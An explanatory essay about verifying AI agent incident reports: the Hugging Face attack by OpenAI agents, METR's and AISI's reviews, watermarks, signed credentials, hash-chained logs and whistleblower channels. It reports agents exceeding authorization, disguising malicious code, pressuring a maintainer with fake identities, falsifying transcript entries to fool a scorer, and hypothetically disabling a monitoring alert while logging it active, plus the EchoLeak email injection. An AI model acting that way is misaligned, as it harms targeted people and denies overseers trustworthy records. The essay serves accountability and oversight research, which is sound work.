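OpenAI's account of the June alert supports the charge of carelessness. But METR's transcripts count against Newport's claim that there was no rogue agent. The agents' instructions were to attack a particular target through a particular weakness. One agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

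Cybernetic Forests' essay *Models Don't Go Rogue* uses figures from the August reports to argue against the "rogue" label. OpenAI had given the agents tasks that nobody could solve and left them an indirect route to the internet. Nearly all of the "1,200 agents" on the message board were copies of one model, so their agreement is less impressive than agreement among 1,200 different models would be. These points are sound, but the essay goes too far in saying that OpenAI had turned off all the safety mechanisms. Although OpenAI had removed the filters and other protections it uses in its products, according to METR neither model was "helpful-only", meaning trained to comply even with harmful requests.

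The remaining disagreement is largely about what "rogue" means. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* quotes Philip Torr, an AI safety expert at Oxford, as saying that the model "wasn't malicious". His statement and the headline can both be right. Many of these agents went rogue if the word means exceeding instructions while acknowledging it in the reasoning text. If it means having malicious intentions, we can't tell from a log whether they did, because reasoning text is an imperfect guide to why a model acts.

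### AI help with the logs

Hugging Face and METR both disclosed that they had used language models to read the logs. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests full of real attack commands, so it used an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines.

METR wrote that it had to "heavily delegate" its analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and produced more than a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, the agent under review had disguised a malicious code change with a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. METR spot-checked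 what it could but could not rule out that the model had misled it.

These disclosures matter more than a label for AI-assisted prose would, because they show that METR's counts and anecdotes may contain errors, perhaps in the agents' favour. They don't establish whether a model also worded any of the published sentences, but the match between the two companies' records doesn't depend on that.

METR also changed its emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. It admits that, when making judgement calls, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. Even a perfect AI-text detector could not reveal these human influences on the wording.

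### The AI Security Institute's 19 actions

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking test with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. A maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

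"19 in 122" means 19 actions across 122 runs, so it isn't a rate of 16%. At least one such action occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. AISI's figures imply that these were nine of 43 runs for Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the other 44. These rates aren't good estimates of how often the behaviour would recur, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some agents found and used instructions that an earlier agent had left online.

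GitHub, which hosts the software project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules and helped AISI remove what the agents had left behind. The public part of the attack is therefore well corroborated. The total of 19 depends on AISI's own review, which combined automated scanning with expert reading. AISI said it planned to have METR review the incident.

AISI was less sure whether the agent understood that its targets were real. In its technical report, AISI called this "uncertain" (quoted in Willison, 2026), and in its incident report it described the evidence so far as mixed. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the test's settings. Replaying the scenario and telling the model that its target is a real, unrelated person would test this better than asking the agent afterwards, though a replay can't show what the agent believed was real in July.

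### Proving who wrote the text

Most reports of AI misbehaviour have no second company to confirm them, so people have proposed other ways to make them more credible, several of which concern only the reports' wording.

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's choice of words. In one common design, software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half before each new word, then nudges the model towards green. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green words. A person would hit green about half the time, so for a text of *n* words the usual score is:

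*z = (green words − n/2) ÷ (√n/2)*

If 140 of 200 words are green, *z* is about 5.7, which human writing would reach by chance far less than once in a million passages. If 35 of 50 words are green, the share is the same but *z* is only 2.8, and about one human passage in 300 would score that high by chance. Watermarks are therefore weak evidence of origin in short statements. They are also weak in text full of commands and file names, where the model has few words to choose from.

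A high watermark score means that a particular developer's model probably produced the wording. Text with a low score could still come from a model, since many models have no watermark and a paraphrase by another model can remove one. Even a correct result is no better than a correct flag from an AI detector at distinguishing a true account translated by a model from a hoax.

Signed content credentials are more useful because they can prove who issued a statement. The issuer attaches a record of a file's origin and edits, then signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed the file. If Alibaba had signed the explanation that FutureLab2025 posted on X, readers would not have had to infer the account's owner from a similar name. The signature would not have shown whether the explanation was right. Credentials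 are also easy to lose, since copying the text into a forum post usually removes the signature.

Some writing software records how an author writes a document, including what they type, paste and delete. Such a record could have helped Sally McGraw, the ghostwriter whose client rejected her sample after detectors flagged it. But someone can fake the record by retyping a model's text by hand, perhaps with a few false starts. The record may also expose a source's name that the author typed and then deleted. And the Ars Technica article, which contained invented quotations, would have had a clean record if its authors wrote it themselves, as Benj Edwards said.

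A California law on police reports, SB 524 of 2025, goes further and requires that when an officer uses AI to write a report, the department keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report. The report must disclose the AI use, and the officer must sign it to confirm that the facts are correct. The department must also record who used the software and which recordings it worked from.

Comparing the draft with the final report would show what the officer changed. If the draft includes a line that the driver had a gun and the officer left it unchanged, a defence lawyer knows that the software wrote it. The lawyer still needs the recording to find out whether the words came from the driver or a television, so the link to the recording may be the law's most valuable part. An AI developer could do the same by keeping a model's first draft of an incident report together with the logs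 the model had read.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets a broader labelling duty. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A developer's public incident report could easily qualify for this exception. A confidential report to a regulator would not need a label because it is not published. The duty also does not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

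Because of the exception, a missing label doesn't mean that a person wrote the text. A label might become a mild warning sign if careful publishers review their reports and stop labelling them, while careless ones just add the label. But a reviewer can read a report closely without checking any logs, so the labelling duty doesn't prove that the reported event happened. At best, it identifies someone to hold responsible.

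### Proving what happened

Ezell and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers prepare two sets of records for each incident involving an agent. The incident report would include logs with private details removed, the exact version of the model, its settings, and a description of every tool the agent could use. The developer would keep a second set for investigators who asked for it, with the complete logs, technical documents, and details such as the state of each tool before and after the agent used it.

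They illustrate the need with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let a malicious email extract private data. Public notices described the flaw but did not explain why the assistant had obeyed the email. They argue that to find out, investigators would need the assistant's reasoning text, its full inputs and outputs, and a history of changes to its defences.

Investigators may also have to rerun the agent to test how often it would behave the same way again. METR could not do this with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI (2026) said in an update on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted research access to it. This was a sensible precaution, but it left METR to work from transcripts.

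Whatever records a developer keeps, readers need to know that nobody has altered them. The usual method relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint. A logging system can make each new fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together:

*fingerprint 2 = hash(fingerprint 1 + entry 2)*

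The system then signs the latest fingerprint. Altering an early entry changes every later fingerprint, so the signed one no longer matches.

Suppose that at 14:05 an agent switches off a monitoring alert and gets the log to record "alert active". The system makes a fingerprint of this false entry and signs it. At 15:00 an engineer notices the mistake and changes "active" to "off". The false entry would have passed a check against the signed fingerprint, but anyone who runs that check now will find that someone has tampered with the log, even though the entry is now true.

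| What someone does | What checking the signed log reveals |
|---|---|
| Edits or deletes an earlier entry | The fingerprints no longer match |
| Cuts off the last few entries and presents an older signature | Nothing, unless an outsider has a later fingerprint |
| Rewrites the whole log and signs it again | Nothing, unless an outsider has an earlier fingerprint |
| Enters something false at the start | Nothing |
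| Runs an agent 50 times and publishes the most alarming log | Nothing |

Transcript entries can be false from the moment they are recorded. METR found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of its transcripts during recording, while looking for ways to convince the automated scorer that they had solved their tasks properly. The falsified entries METR found were small, obvious tests, and it could not rule out subtler ones. If OpenAI had signed every transcript as the system recorded it, these false entries would still have had valid signatures.

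The best protection is a second log that the agent can't reach. In the example, the monitoring service's log might show that the alert stopped at 14:05. Hugging Face's platform logs provided this protection in the July attack, because OpenAI's agents would have had to falsify both companies' records in the same way.

An outside time stamp helps readers detect rewritten logs. The logging system sends the log's latest fingerprint to an independent service, which records when it arrived and never sees the log. This proves that the log existed in that form by then. If Cursor had done this every minute, Jer Crane could have published his whole session with the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, and readers could have confirmed that he had not rewritten his instructions afterwards. A hoaxer can get a time stamp too, and a week's delay after the supposed event leaves plenty of time to invent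 a log. If the stamp is from the same minute as the event, any hoax must have been planned in advance.

### Privacy, trade secrets and whistleblowers

Complete logs can contain customers' messages, passwords and medical details. Hugging Face used a model on its own machines, which kept the stolen credentials in its logs from leaving the company. Ezell and colleagues note that some AI developers agree to store no data for certain approved customers. That protects privacy well, but the developer would have no log to sign or share after an incident.

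A company can publish the harmless entries and replace each private one with its fingerprint, so readers can still confirm that the visible entries are unchanged. The system should add random characters to each entry before fingerprinting it, or someone could find a hidden name by trying likely ones until a fingerprint matched. Readers still have to trust the company that the hidden entries wouldn't change their understanding of what happened.

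An investigator who has seen everything can reduce that problem. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning text, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. The public can't compare these with the originals, but people who did vouch for them and can answer questions about them.

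Anonymous whistleblowers are harder to accommodate because most proofs of origin identify someone. An employee who signs a report with her own key reveals her identity, and a record of her typing may do the same. If her employer routinely signs its logs, though, she can leak one and outsiders can confirm that it is genuine without knowing who she is. The company could try to catch leakers by giving each employee a slightly different copy.

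She would be safer giving the log to a trusted intermediary than posting it herself. Wei and Heim describe such an arrangement in US aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, has NASA run its voluntary reporting system. NASA has no power to punish airlines and can guarantee reporters' anonymity, so people are more willing to come forward.

A similar body for AI could check a leaked log's signature, privately question the employee who leaked it and publish its findings without her name. To confirm the event, it would usually have to ask the company for records, and a request for one session could expose her if only three people had access to it. The body could instead ask for a month of logs from several teams, but it would then have to protect far more private data.
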